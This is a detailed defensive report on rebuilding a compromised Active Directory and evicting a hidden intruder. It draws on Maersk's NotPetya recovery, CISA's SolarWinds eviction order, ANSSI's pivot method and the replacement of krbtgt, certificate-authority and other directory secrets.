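| Time to reinstall servers and PCs | 10 days | Snabe, in Shepherd |
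| Time to rebuild all laptops | 4 weeks | Banks (2019), in Infosecurity Magazine |
| Time to rebuild all technology | 5 weeks | Deloitte |
| Time until the last rebuilding work ended | Close to 2 months | WIRED |
| Time until the business was fully back | 3 months | Banks (2025), in Infosecurity Magazine |
| Cost, including lost revenue, IT restoration and extra operating costs | $250–300 million | Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* |
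| Cost, including $30 million for recovery | $350 million | Banks (2019), in Idaho National Laboratory |
| Cost of the attack and recovery, without lost revenue | $700 million | Banks (2025), in Infosecurity Magazine |

Most of the recovery times are compatible because they describe different stages, but Snabe's figure of ten days is an exception. It may be right for the servers, but Banks says the laptops took four weeks, and WIRED reports that Maersk could start returning computers to most of its staff only after about two weeks.

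Banks reports more infected servers than the 6,200 he says Maersk owned, which suggests that the two counts come from different inventories.

Different definitions can't explain the gap between the cost estimates. The official figure includes lost revenue and Banks's latest does not, so the official one should be larger, but it is less than half as large. Computer Weekly adds to the confusion by describing the $350 million as lost revenue alone. Most of the employees WIRED spoke to suspected that the company's accountants had set the official figure too low, and they may have been right. The official range is still safer to use, because the annual report is a formal statement to shareholders from soon after the event, while the $700 million comes from the article with the other doubtful details.

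### Why an offline copy may not be clean

Maersk could use its surviving copy because NotPetya was fast, automatic and destructive. The malware wiped whatever it reached, and it couldn't reach a domain controller that had no power. Switching off a controller protects it from later attacks but doesn't undo changes an intruder has already made to it.

Even Maersk's copy didn't clearly predate the intrusion. If the power cut lasted 48 hours, as Banks says, it can't have begun before June 25, three days after the malicious update arrived. The update contained a backdoor that could collect data and run any code its operators chose. ISSP, a Ukrainian security firm that helped victims, told WIRED that the attackers had months of access to victims' networks and caused the destruction partly to remove the evidence.

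None of these sources reports that anyone altered Maersk's directory before the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview* (2019) quotes the chief executive as saying there had been no data breach. But if ISSP's theory were true of Maersk, the rescued drive could have contained an intruder's account.

In the 2025 public-sector intrusion that Microsoft described, a domain controller that lost power between the intruder's two visits would have looked healthy, but the intruder would already have had its krbtgt key. Restoring from a surviving copy is riskier after months of espionage, as in the SolarWinds intrusions, because the intruder has had time to make changes as well as copy secrets.

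An offline copy is valuable because it preserves the users, groups and identifiers that other systems depend on, but responders have to clean it before they reconnect it.

### What to store beforehand

The most important item is an offline backup of the directory. Banks argues that an organization must expect an attack to hit any online backup, and suggests disconnecting backups in weekly rotation. This need not be expensive, since Maersk's entire copy fit on one hard drive. That drive also held the directory's secrets, so an offline backup needs to be encrypted and kept in a safe, with the decryption key stored outside the systems the backup is meant to restore. Keeping several backups of different ages improves the chance that one predates an intrusion.

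The index to the backups should be stored with them. NotPetya did not infect Maersk's central storage network, but the index to its contents was on an infected Windows server. A printed list of domain controllers, with their locations and the people responsible for them, would also have shortened the search that ended in West Africa.

Maersk designed its new Windows installation during the crisis and then struggled to distribute it. An organization can prepare one in advance and keep copies at its main sites, along with the installation files for its domain controllers and backup software, the licence keys, and a few laptops that have never joined the domain.

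The office phones ran over the same network as everything else, so when Banks shut the network down, he sent his assistant to write phone numbers on a sheet of paper. Semperis recommends that responders assemble a team and set up communications before they choose a backup, and both steps depend on contact details that survive the attack. The contact list should include people outside the organization. Technology companies and consultancies could not supply some of the scarce skills Maersk needed, so it borrowed engineers from customers, partners and suppliers.

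Administrators also need accounts that work when the directory doesn't. NotPetya damaged the software that managed Maersk's virtual servers. Repairing such a system is harder if every administrator normally logs in to it through the directory. Emergency accounts should cover the hypervisors, backup system, network equipment and cloud tenant, and their credentials should be kept on paper with each domain controller's emergency password. Someone has to test these credentials regularly and change them after each use.

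Maersk had not planned for losing all its technology at once. Banks now recommends separating the business continuity plan from the IT recovery plan, so that whoever writes the continuity plan has to assume there are no computers.

### The 24-hour target

Powell said that nine days to recover a directory "isn't good enough" and that companies should aspire to 24 hours, because they can't repair anything else until the directory is back. Neither Dark Reading nor The Daily Swig mentions a test in which Maersk achieved that goal.

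A backup in a safe would not have been enough for Maersk to restore its directory within a day. On Banks's timeline, the company had the surviving copy by the end of the third day and finished rebuilding the directory by the ninth. Having the copy from the start would have saved three days at most. The rebuild took the other six, during which staff were also setting up laptops and working with improvised equipment. To cut the rebuild to a day, an organization would have to rehearse it with the people, machines and backups it would use in a real attack.

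Many organizations are apparently still poorly prepared to restore a directory. Quest Software (2025), which sells tools for managing and recovering Active Directory, still lists the backup process among the main weaknesses of directories and asks how often organizations practise their recovery plans. There is also little public evidence of how quickly a directory can be restored, because victims seldom publish timelines. Powell said that NotPetya had hit two very large US companies harder than Maersk, but he would not name them.

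The target also assumes that the copy is safe to use. If an intruder may have changed the directory, 24 hours leaves little time to examine it. Restoring it too soon can waste more time than it saves, as it did for the responders in Beasley's account who had to restore one forest eight times. A better target is a working directory on an isolated network within 24 hours, with reconnection only after the examination is finished.

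## Evicting a hidden intruder in the right order

By the time Maersk began to rebuild, the malware had done its damage and no attacker was watching the repair. In the SolarWinds attack, a foreign intelligence service was inside the victims' networks reading their email, so it could see a repair coming and prepare another way back in.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises civilian federal agencies on security and can order them to act. Its *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, published in May 2021, lists the steps for removing a hidden intruder and the order in which to take them.

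### The SolarWinds intrusion

Administrators commonly gave Orion, the SolarWinds network-management product, wide privileges, so an intruder who controlled an Orion server was already close to controlling the rest of the network.

The Government Accountability Office's audit for Congress, *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), dates the first breach of SolarWinds' network to January 2019. In February 2020 the intruders began adding malicious code to a file that the company included in Orion updates, which customers could download from late March to early June. The code lay dormant for about two weeks, then gathered information about its surroundings and contacted the intruders' servers. The intruders chose which victims to pursue.

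SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a malicious update, but that the intruders compromised fewer than 100. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. A security firm found the campaign in November 2020 and made it public in December. The US government attributed it to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service in April 2021.

CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* describes cases in which the intruders got in without Orion, by guessing passwords or using poorly protected administrator credentials. An organization that had never run Orion could not assume it was safe.

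Details of how much the intruders took are still emerging. Gizmodo's *The SolarWinds Hack Was More Humiliating for the Government Than We Thought* describes a redacted report by the Treasury's inspector general, made public through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The report shows the intruders were active in Treasury email accounts.

CISA wrote its eviction guidance for networks with evidence that the intruders had gone beyond first contact. The guidance also covers any organization whose Orion server suddenly stopped contacting the intruders before December 14, 2020, if the organization's own staff hadn't caused it. When an implant (a hidden program that gives an intruder access) goes silent, the intruder may have switched to a better one.

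### Preparing where the intruder cannot see

CISA found that the intruders targeted the email accounts of key staff, including incident responders. If a team plans an eviction by email, the intruder may read the plan.

CISA tells organizations to write an operational security plan and share it through channels outside the compromised system. A new chat service doesn't qualify if staff sign in with their usual company login. The plan covers how staff and leaders will communicate, whom to call for decisions, what to tell outsiders, and which ordinary business may continue on the suspect network. Some routine email may need to continue there because the intruder may notice if the IT department suddenly stops emailing about IT.

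Defense Daily reports that the inspector general of CISA's parent department found the agency had no secure communications system for its SolarWinds response, too few staff and not enough secure space. FCW's *CISA still has work to do to fix agency weaknesses* (2023) quotes the inspector general on the result, "the frequent loss or delayed delivery of critical information". An organization should choose and test its emergency communications channel before an incident.

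Once the team has a safe channel, it works out how far the compromise could extend. CISA treats all machines that share a trust or any account credentials with Orion as one network. The team also lists every identity provider the organization uses and every system that accepts its logins. If a forgotten domain still has a trust with the main one, leaving it out of the eviction gives the intruder a way back.

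To trace the exposed credentials, staff list every credential stored or used on the Orion server, then every system those credentials reached, then the credentials exposed on those systems, and so on. If they can't confirm that all this activity was harmless, CISA tells them to assume the intruder has the most powerful administrator credentials on the server, and may have had them for months.

To prepare for the repair, staff record the setting that links each cloud account to its directory entry so they can reconnect the two later. They also make sure machines will stay on during the eviction to receive the changes. That is difficult with the laptops of remote workers, so CISA suggests confining those to small separate networks until someone has checked them.

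CISA also schedules a good deal of visible work for this phase, such as tightening firewall rules, blocking connections between workstations and collecting more data from each machine. An intruder with administrator access could notice any of it, and CISA doesn't say how to hide it. A cautious team would start with read-only work, such as copying logs and mapping trusts, then make changes that could pass for routine maintenance, and leave any action against a known implant until the day the network goes offline.

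The eviction method is public. CISA issued its order to agencies on April 22, 2021, and published it with the guidance on May 14, two months before the main deadline, so the intruders could read the steps too. A victim has to keep secret what it has found and when it will act.

### The steps in CISA's order

CISA says that agencies must complete the steps fully and in the order given. It doesn't explain why most of the steps come where they do, so most of the reasons in the table are inferences from how the systems work.

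| Step | What staff do | Why at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the internet connection | Disconnect the whole network | The intruder can't watch the repair, react to it or collect new secrets |
| Reset the krbtgt key twice | Begin the second reset only after the first has finished | Forged tickets stop working before anyone builds new machines, and in a large directory the change spreads slowly |
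| Remove known malware | Delete the implants found during preparation | Staff can do this while they wait for the resets |
| Check routers, switches and other network devices | Compare their software with the maker's published fingerprints, reload clean copies and restart | Restarting a device earlier could interrupt the resets |
| Cancel suspicious second factors | Remove any login device that nobody can account for | An intruder's device would otherwise remain valid after the password changes |
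| Rebuild machines | Reinstall the machines that the intruder altered | A compromised machine could capture new passwords |
| Take back administration | Set up secure workstations, separate administrator accounts and a different local password on each machine | Administrators need safe machines from which to change everything else |
| Replace the other secrets | Change the passwords of administrators, services, users and network devices | The machines that will handle the new passwords should now be clean |
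| Separate and repair the cloud tenant | Cut its link to the directory, then review its administrators, applications and settings | The tenant accepts logins from the directory, so a compromised directory could undo the repair |
| Clear what remains | Empty stored network addresses, make machines change their own passwords sooner, and restart everything | Restarting removes tickets and programs that exist only in memory |
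| Verify | Check every task on every system and isolate unfinished machines | A missed machine can do little harm while the network is offline |
| Reconnect | Tell senior leaders what remains undone, and let them decide | Any surviving implant regains its connection to the intruder |

Leaders have to be confident in the work before they reconnect, and CISA warns that discoveries made during the work may add tasks. After reconnecting, agencies have 60 days to finish restricting their administrators' accounts while they watch for signs that the intruder is still there.

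CISA expects the network to be offline for three to five days. Before starting, agencies have to identify which critical functions will stop. The effects can reach well beyond the organization. For example, when the Treasury's financial crimes bureau shut systems down after a hack, it extended reporting deadlines for affected financial institutions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*).

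As an exception, an agency may leave its clean systems running if it can identify every compromised machine, account and system connected to the internet, and take them all offline without affecting the rest. But CISA adds that an intruder with stolen credentials will often look like an ordinary user, so few agencies with a compromised directory could be sure they had found everything. An agency that wrongly claims the exception leaves the intruder connected throughout the repair.

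The cloud tenant stays online when the office network is disconnected, so an intruder with the token-signing key can keep reading cloud email while staff rebuild machines. Since CISA puts the tenant near the end of the eviction sequence, an organization with valuable data there has good reason to have a second team work on it in parallel, over a separate, clean connection.

### What federal agencies had to do, and by when

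CISA's *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise*, an emergency directive issued in December 2020 and expanded with further orders over the following months, set the deadlines. Agencies with evidence of deeper intrusion had until noon on July 16, 2021, or 90 days from any later discovery. All of these agencies had to complete the preparation, and those that found further hostile activity while doing so also had to carry out the eviction and the work that follows it.

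Agencies could depart from the instructions if they documented and justified each deviation. An agency that could not finish in time had to give CISA a plan with a completion date.

### Whether the krbtgt key should come so early

An undiscovered implant on a domain controller can read the new krbtgt key as soon as the reset finishes. CISA nevertheless has agencies reset the key before they remove malware, or at best at the same time, and well before they rebuild machines.

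Resetting the key before wiping an infected controller works if the network is completely offline. An implant on the controller can read the new key but can't send it anywhere, and the stolen copy disappears if staff wipe the controller before they reconnect. Resetting early also lets staff use the waiting time for other work, and it prevents an intruder who still has some route into the network from using old forged tickets to reach the newly built machines.

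But this depends on staff finding every external connection and every implant. CISA acknowledges that an agency must understand all its connections before it can sever them, and a network with more than 100 linked domains probably has some that nobody remembers. CISA also tells agencies to reinstall machines that the intruder is known to have altered, but says they may not need to reinstall a machine if the intruder read data on it and left no sign of changing anything. A controller with a well-hidden implant would look the same, so it could stay in service and hold the new key. The intruder could then start forging tickets again when the network reconnects.

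The remedy takes fairly little work. An organization can keep the early reset, reinstall every controller whether or not it looks compromised, and then reset the krbtgt key twice more before reconnecting. CISA's list of secrets to replace after the rebuild doesn't include this key, so a team that follows the list exactly would skip the last two resets.

CISA's earlier alert is stricter, saying that a total identity compromise requires fully rebuilding identity and trust services, and that rebuilding the whole environment is safest in many cases. An agency that followed this advice would reinstall its controllers anyway, but the new key would still have been on them before the reinstall.

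### ANSSI's isolated copy

ANSSI avoids the problem by never putting the new secrets on an old controller. In its worked example, for a forest with a single domain, staff install a new controller, which ANSSI calls a pivot, on an isolated network and shut down everything else except one old controller. The pivot copies the directory from the old controller, and staff then disconnect the two. They clean the directory and replace its secrets on the pivot.

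Meanwhile, others install new controllers, which never communicate with the old ones. The first new controller copies the cleaned directory from the pivot. Staff then securely dispose of the pivot, because it holds the organization's new secrets. The remaining new controllers copy from the first one, and staff restart the information system only after that.

The weak point is when the pivot copies the old directory. During the transfer, ANSSI has analysts watch the network traffic for anything other than normal copying. They also compare the pivot's files and settings before and after. If something gets across, they have one machine to examine rather than dozens.

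ANSSI also describes a way to replace controllers one at a time without stopping the organization's work, but it warns that the intruder may compromise the new controllers while staff are installing them.

CISA and ANSSI give opposite instructions about ordinary machines. CISA wants them switched on for as long as possible, because its method is to repair the directory in place and every machine has to receive the changes. ANSSI recommends shutting the whole system down, because applications may suffer lasting damage if they run without a domain controller. Microsoft Exchange mail servers, for example, may be impossible to recover. An organization has to choose its method before it tells staff what to do with their computers, because mixing the two could leave it with broken mail servers or machines that missed the changes.

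They also differ in how much they try to do at once. ANSSI first evicts the intruder from the trusted core, then uses the core as a base for clearing the rest of the network, in a process that can last several months. CISA has agencies deal with the core, the ordinary machines and the cloud tenant in one sequence, with the network offline for most of a week. ANSSI's approach lets an organization work carefully on the most dangerous systems, but the intruder may remain in less important ones for longer.

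Within the core, however, ANSSI requires staff to treat all the domains of a forest at the same time, because an intruder in an untreated domain can retake a cleaned one. CISA implies a similar rule by defining a network as everything that shares a trust or credentials, but doesn't state it. For a company that has grown through mergers, this rule may affect the size of the job more than any other.

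ANSSI's order is better for the directory, because it doesn't depend on finding every implant on the old controllers. CISA's list covers more, including network devices, second factors and the cloud. An organization can combine the two reasonably well by cutting its internet connection as CISA advises, rebuilding the directory on a pivot, and then working through the rest of CISA's list from the new trusted core.

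### Acting early or watching longer

An intruder can keep taking data while defenders study the intrusion. But if defenders act before they have found every way in, they reveal what they know, and the intruder returns through one they missed.

Quick action helped in the first days of the SolarWinds response. On December 13, 2020, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect or switch off Orion immediately and to report by noon the next day. Agencies with trained staff and tools to hand had to copy the servers' memory or disks first. The rest were to disconnect without doing so, even though switching a server off destroys the evidence in its memory. By December 15, several private companies had together redirected the domain that the malicious code contacted, which made the dormant copies useless.

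Both measures made sense because the campaign was already public, which left little secrecy to protect, and because the measures closed an entrance in thousands of networks that the intruders had not yet explored. But they did much less for the victims that mattered most to the intruders. CISA warned that the infection would probably continue where the intruders had already moved to other channels. It also advised that once an intruder has administrator credentials or is forging tokens, fixing individual accounts and servers is unlikely to remove the intruder.

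This is a strong argument for investigating before an eviction, but the investigation depends on having logs. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) quotes a passage in which officials told GAO that some agencies kept their logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. Even 180 days of logs on December 13 reached back only to mid-June, after SolarWinds had stopped distributing the malicious updates. With each further day of watching, another day of the intrusion's history would have been lost. Copying the logs to a safe place is therefore urgent, whenever the team decides to evict the intruder.

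CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (March 2021), a note for leaders, presents the choice as one between a costly eviction and a long, undetected intrusion. It tells leaders to assess the risk and commit resources immediately. Yet agencies didn't get their eviction instructions until late April, and the deadline was seven months after the intrusion was discovered. Some of that time presumably went into working out a method. That method is now published, so an organization starting today has less excuse for taking as long.

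A reasonable rule is to keep watching the intruder only while the investigation is still finding new ways in, and to set a final date at the start. The team should act sooner if the intruder seems to know about the investigation or seems to be preparing an attack that would destroy systems. GAO notes that the SolarWinds intruders had enough access to do far more destructive things than spy. During the watching period, staff can sometimes reduce the loss quietly, for example by moving the most sensitive files elsewhere under an ordinary pretext.

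### How the agencies fared

According to GAO, eight agencies had reported on their progress by August 2021, a month after the deadline. Four had completed the preparation and either finished the eviction or planned to, but all four deviated from the guidance. The other four had completed only the preparation and, based on what they reported finding, did not have to go further. CISA was still reviewing the responses.

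GAO doesn't describe the deviations. They could have been minor, or an agency could have skipped the days offline altogether. The audit therefore can't show whether agencies that followed CISA's sequence did better than those that didn't.

The claim that four agencies needed no eviction also depends on how well they could detect activity on their own networks. CISA required agencies to report whether they had enough data to reconstruct what had happened in the past 180 days. Of the 23 major civilian agencies whose answers GAO collected, eleven said they did, six said they did not, and the rest gave no clear answer or said the question didn't apply to them. GAO doesn't say whether any of the six were among the four that stopped after the preparation, but an agency that lacked that data could easily have missed signs of an intruder.

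GAO concluded that CISA's work had given "a degree of confidence" that the intruders were gone, but that they might still have hidden access to some agencies and companies.

### What CISA offers now

CISA has since archived its May 2021 notice of the eviction guidance and warns that archived pages may not reflect current policy. Most of the reasoning still holds, because Active Directory still relies on the krbtgt key and intruders still steal it. But the guidance uses old product names and refers to tools chosen for one particular intruder.

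CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced a more general replacement on July 30. MITRE, a non-profit research organization, developed it under contract. The free tool combines COUN7ER, a database of more than 100 countermeasures, with Playbook-NG, a web application that selects from them.

If responders find that an intruder has been copying passwords from a server's memory, they can look up that technique in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of intruders' methods, and enter its number into Playbook-NG. The application returns the matching countermeasures. Each entry explains what the action should achieve, what to prepare, what could go wrong and how to carry it out. Responders can also paste in a whole report, and the application will extract the technique numbers, or they can start with a template for a known threat, such as ransomware or the Chinese hacking group Volt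 Typhoon.

CISA's fact sheet *Eviction Strategies Tool* distinguishes eradication, which removes malware and other technical traces, from eviction, which is a coordinated effort against a person who may try to come back or retaliate.

CISA's Eviction Strategies Tool seems better suited to eradication. It gives responders a good list of what to do, but they have to work out the order themselves. Jermaine Roebuck of CISA told MeriTalk that organizations struggle with "the correct sequencing of actions" and said the tool would help them. However, the *Eviction Strategies Tool User Guide* describes two ways to arrange a playbook, by countermeasure or by the intruder's technique, and neither puts the actions in chronological order.

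Its other limit is that it mainly matches countermeasures to techniques that responders have already seen. It adds a few baseline measures to each custom playbook, but it can't suggest a specific response to an implant that nobody has found. In its older guidance, CISA deals with that uncertainty by telling agencies to assume their administrator credentials are compromised and to replace every password, whatever the investigation shows.

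For a compromised directory, the archived guidance is still the better source for the order of work, with ANSSI's method for the controllers. Playbook-NG is useful for the details of each step. Teams can also use it for exercises by pasting in a published report of another organization's intrusion. In a real incident, the team should build the playbook on a computer outside the compromised network. Playbook-NG keeps no record of what users enter, but the exported file lists everything the defenders know and plan to do.

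## Rebuilding the directory and replacing its secrets

With the network offline, staff can begin work on the directory. They have to put a clean copy of the database on clean machines and invalidate every secret the intruder may have copied. The two jobs depend on each other, because a new secret is useless if the intruder can read it.

### Getting the database onto clean machines

In ANSSI's method, staff clean the database on a pivot, a temporary domain controller on an isolated network. ANSSI's worked example begins while the old network is still running, with staff choosing which old controller to switch off last and checking that it has received every part of the database from the others. Otherwise they could lose a change stored only on a controller they are about to retire.

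The pivot runs a new, fully updated copy of Windows and restricts which programs may start. A firewall separates it from the old network. ANSSI also suggests running the pivot in memory, so that nothing persists on its disk, and notes that staff can transfer the database without a network link. Either precaution makes it harder for malware on the old controller to spread with the data.

The permanent controllers take the names and network addresses of the machines they replace, which reduces problems when applications restart. An old controller must never run at the same time as its replacement.

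Microsoft's incident responders use a slightly different method to recover from attacks by Octo Tempest, a criminal group that tricks and threatens staff to get in and often deploys ransomware. *Octo Tempest* (rpeckham, 2024), a post by a Microsoft employee under a username, describes their playbook. The responders prefer to restore a good backup of one controller per domain. If they have none, they can use a snapshot or move one good controller from each domain into an isolated network. They clean the directory there, build new controllers beside the original and then retire it.

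This takes less equipment, but the new controllers copy their data from a machine that may still have its old Windows installation. ANSSI's pivot puts a freshly installed machine between them, which seems worth setting up one temporary server whenever the starting point is a controller from the compromised network.

A forest with several domains needs one recovered controller for each domain. Microsoft's procedure starts with the root domain, which contains the groups that control the whole forest and the address records that controllers use to find one another. Staff can recover several domains at once, as long as they recover each parent before its children. They then connect the recovered controllers on an isolated network and test that they copy data to one another correctly.

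Restoring a backup also restores the passwords that were in use when it was made. The team needs those passwords to log in, so Microsoft advises storing old administrator and recovery-mode passwords securely for as long as the matching backups are usable.

### From one controller to a working forest

The playbook rpeckham describes has thirteen steps, which are the same for every domain. Microsoft's reference guide covers most of the same material in a slightly different order.

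Staff begin by deleting the database entries for all the other controllers, because controllers use these entries to determine where to copy changes. Staff also delete the old controllers' address records, so that computers don't try to log in through machines that no longer exist.

Staff then assign the directory's controlling roles to the recovered controller. Any ordinary controller can make most changes, but only one at a time can perform a few tasks, such as changing the structure of the database or allocating identifiers for new accounts. Normally, the controller that holds a role hands it to another. Here the old holder is switched off, so staff seize the role, meaning they assign it without a handover.

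A directory restored from a backup can reissue account numbers that were assigned after the backup was made. Suppose the backup dates from Monday, and an employee joined on Tuesday. The directory gave her account the number 5001, and an administrator gave that number access to the payroll folder. The restored directory has no record of her account, but the folder's permissions still include 5001, so the next person to join could receive that number and access to the payroll. Microsoft therefore tells staff to raise the counter that assigns account numbers by 100,000 and discard any numbers the controller was holding in reserve. This problem mainly concerns backups, because a pivot copied from the live directory still has the recent accounts.

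Staff next reset the passwords for the controller's own machine account, the krbtgt account and the built-in administrator, each of them twice, and then the passwords on the trusts between domains. The resets are also meant to stop any old controllers still running from exchanging data with the recovered ones. A controller that loses power and comes back a week later, like the one that saved Maersk, is a hazard in this kind of recovery. Microsoft says it can be difficult to guarantee that every old controller in a large forest is off, but that only taking them offline guarantees that they can't replicate.

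Every controller has a copy of a shared folder called SYSVOL, which holds the policy files. These contain settings and scripts that Windows applies across the domain. Staff need to inspect the files before marking the recovered copy as authoritative, because every later controller will copy it. Microsoft's responders often find that intruders have used group policy to create scheduled tasks, and an authoritative copy would deliver such a task to every machine the policy covers.

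Staff can then install the remaining controllers. Microsoft recommends resetting the administrators' passwords before this stage and making a new backup of each recovered controller once the forest is stable.

### The krbtgt double reset

Domain controllers accept tickets made with the current krbtgt key or the one before it. An administrator who resets the krbtgt password must type a new one, but Windows ignores it and generates a strong password instead.

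The table shows a reset on a working network. Key A was stolen, and keys B and C replace it. The first reset takes an hour to reach every controller, tickets last the default ten hours, and the intruder has a forged ticket valid for ten years.

| Time | What happens | Keys that controllers accept | Forged ticket made with key A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 08:00 | Normal operation | A and its predecessor | Works |
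| 08:00 | Staff reset the password on one controller | B and A there, still A elsewhere | Works |
| 09:00 | The reset reaches the last controller | B and A | Works |
| 19:00 | The last genuine ticket made with A expires | B and A | Works |
| 19:30 | Staff reset the password again | C and B there, still B and A elsewhere | Fails at that controller |
| 20:30 | The second reset reaches the last controller | C and B | Fails everywhere |

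A second reset won't disturb users if it happens after the first has reached every controller and the longest ticket lifetime has then passed. In this example, the first reset is at 08:00, takes one hour to reach every controller, and is followed by a ten-hour ticket lifetime, so the earliest time for the second is 19:00.

Microsoft's *Reset the krbtgt password* says to wait ten hours between resets because that is the default ticket lifetime, or longer if the organization has changed the default. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice CM0050* (2025) also says to wait at least ten hours, mainly so that the first reset can spread through a large directory. The time the reset takes to spread adds to the ticket lifetime, because a distant controller may keep issuing tickets with the old key until the reset reaches it. With a wait of exactly ten hours, a few users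 would lose their tickets slightly early, and most of their computers would get new ones.

A controller that misses the first reset is a bigger problem because, after the second, it may still be issuing tickets with key A, which the others no longer accept. Shaikh and Garg, two Microsoft engineers, warn that a controller that wasn't replicating during the resets may have trouble with its trust relationships. CISA and ANSSI tell staff to check replication before they start. CISA adds that a domain may have replication problems if nobody has ever changed its krbtgt password, because the old key may use outdated encryption.

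Resetting twice in quick succession stops the forged ticket sooner, but it also cancels everyone's genuine tickets. Shaikh and Garg say that applications then all contact the controllers at once, which can overload the controllers, and that some non-Windows machines can't get a new ticket until the old one expires. The *KRBTGT Password Reset Guide* from FRSecure, a security consultancy, distinguishes maintenance resets from emergency ones and recommends only the maintenance method, in which staff wait for the first reset to replicate before doing the second.

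On a pivot or a single restored controller, staff can do the second reset straight after the first, because there are no other controllers to update and no users whose tickets need to last. Microsoft's instructions don't mention this exception, although they are part of its forest recovery guide. Staff following CISA's SolarWinds plan do have to wait, because they reset the key on the existing controllers.

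Some related keys must be replaced separately. Each read-only controller, a type often found in branch offices, has its own krbtgt account. Organizations that let Entra ID issue Kerberos tickets also have a krbtgt_AzureAD account. Staff replace its key with a dedicated command.

### When two resets are not enough

Resetting the password twice does not lock out an intruder who can still read the directory. Suppose the network in the table is connected to the internet. At noon the intruder uses the ticket forged with key A to pose as an administrator and gets a controller's secrets, including key B. When staff reset the password again that evening, the controllers stop accepting A but still accept B, so the intruder forges a ticket with B and uses it to get C. A third reset would fail for the same reason. Staff have to do at least one complete double reset while the intruder cannot read the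 new keys.

Tickets for individual servers also remain valid after the second reset, because they depend on each server's own key. An intruder who obtained one just before the reset can normally use it for up to ten more hours.

An intruder who has the server's key can make new tickets for that server indefinitely. This key comes from the server's machine password, which Windows changes every 30 days by default. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that each machine starts this change itself, and that the directory still accepts machines whose passwords are years old. An intruder who controls a server can therefore stop its password from changing. Staff have to reset the machine passwords too, and repair the connection of any machine whose password no longer matches the directory's record.

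ANSSI notes that the resets can also reveal an intruder who is still on the network, because domain controllers log an error when someone tries an old password or a ticket made with the stolen krbtgt key. In the first days, programs that nobody has updated and employees typing old passwords will cause many innocent errors, but an error from a disabled administrator account deserves immediate attention.

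### Other secrets that let an intruder return

A compromised forest contains several other secrets that an intruder can use to get back in. Staff can replace all of those in the table, unlike the DPAPI backup keys, which Microsoft provides no supported way to replace.

| Secret | What an intruder can do with it | How staff replace it | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority's private key | Make login certificates in any user's name | Set up an authority with a new key and make the directory refuse the old one | Smart-card logins, VPNs and internal websites that use the old certificates |
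| KDS root key | Calculate the passwords of managed service accounts | Create a new root key and replace the accounts that used the old one | Programs that run under the old accounts, until staff reconfigure them |
| Trust password | Log in from one domain to another | Set the same new password on both sides | Logins between the two domains, until both sides match |
| Recovery-mode password | Get into a domain controller with its emergency account | Reset it on each controller | Nothing that users would notice |

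ANSSI's list also includes the account that copies password hashes to the cloud and the machine account of any server that sends updates to domain controllers.

A certificate authority issues certificates, which are digital documents that can replace a password at login. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, an intruder who copies the authority's private key can forge certificates for any user, and the theft is difficult to detect. The authority can log an event when someone backs up its whole database, but exporting only the private key and certificate doesn't trigger that event.

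The response depends on whether the intruder took the certificate authority's private key. If they only fraudulently obtained certificates from the authority, it has a record of each one, and Microsoft says staff can revoke them. If they took the key, Microsoft says to assume that every certificate from that authority may be compromised. The authority has no record of certificates forged with the stolen key, so staff can't look them up and revoke them. Staff need to set up a new authority with a new key and remove the old authority from the directory's list of authorities trusted for login.

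Restoring the certificate authority from a backup can undo this work. *Recover an ADCS platform from compromise* (dmayes, 2024), another Microsoft post, describes a procedure in which staff select "Use existing key" and import the key from the backup. This is appropriate when ransomware has destroyed the server, but after a theft it puts the stolen key back into service. A hurried reader could miss the difference because the title refers to recovery from compromise.

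Microsoft's *How to decommission a Windows enterprise certification authority* warns that computers will reject the old certificates if they try to validate them after the authority is gone. The best time to retire the old authority is while the network is offline, because the services that depend on certificates are already down and the intruder can't use a forged one. Staff should keep an encrypted, offline copy of the old authority's database, because some authorities store copies of employees' private keys there, and people may need those keys to open old encrypted files and emails.

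**KDS root keys.** Programs use managed service accounts to log in. A domain controller calculates each account's password from the KDS root key and certain details of the account, and by default it calculates a new one every 30 days. An intruder who has copied the root key and those details can calculate the new passwords too, so the automatic changes don't lock them out.

Microsoft's *How to recover from a Golden gMSA attack* tells staff to create a new root key and wait ten hours before relying on it. Existing accounts keep using passwords from the old key until their next scheduled change. If the team knows when the old key was stolen, it can force an earlier change by restoring the accounts from a backup made before the theft, which makes the controllers treat the accounts' passwords as due for renewal.

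If the team doesn't know the date and can't wait, it has to replace the accounts. Staff disable the old ones, create new ones, transfer the service names and configure each program to use its new account. The new accounts have different identifiers, so staff also have to rewrite any permission that named an old account directly. They delete the old accounts and the old root key only after finishing these steps.

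ANSSI requires this renewal only for managed accounts in Tier 0. Microsoft suggests doing it in every domain of the forest, because defenders usually don't know exactly what the intruder saw. ANSSI's narrower scope is reasonable for the first few days, but it still lets the intruder log in as accounts outside Tier 0, such as the one that runs the payroll database. Malyanker, a researcher at Semperis, found that a stolen root key also exposes delegated managed service accounts, a newer type that an older inventory may not include.

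Two domains that trust each other share a password. Microsoft's *Reset a trust password on one side of the trust* tells staff to set the same new password in both domains as they recover each one. They run the reset command only once on each side because it automatically resets the password twice.

A trust with another company is harder to repair because the partner has to make the same change at about the same time. The playbook that rpeckham describes removes external trusts. This cuts off partners but gives the team time to check whether the partner's own directory is safe. ANSSI warns that if a trust is weakly configured, an intruder in the outside domain may be able to pose as almost any user or machine except the built-in accounts. Staff should check the trust's settings before restoring it.

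**Recovery-mode passwords.** Every domain controller has an emergency account for repairing it when the directory isn't running. Microsoft's *How to reset the Directory Services Restore Mode administrator account password* describes the command for changing that account's password, which staff run for one server at a time. ANSSI recommends a random password for each account, kept in a vault that people can open without the directory.

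### Permissions that no password reset removes

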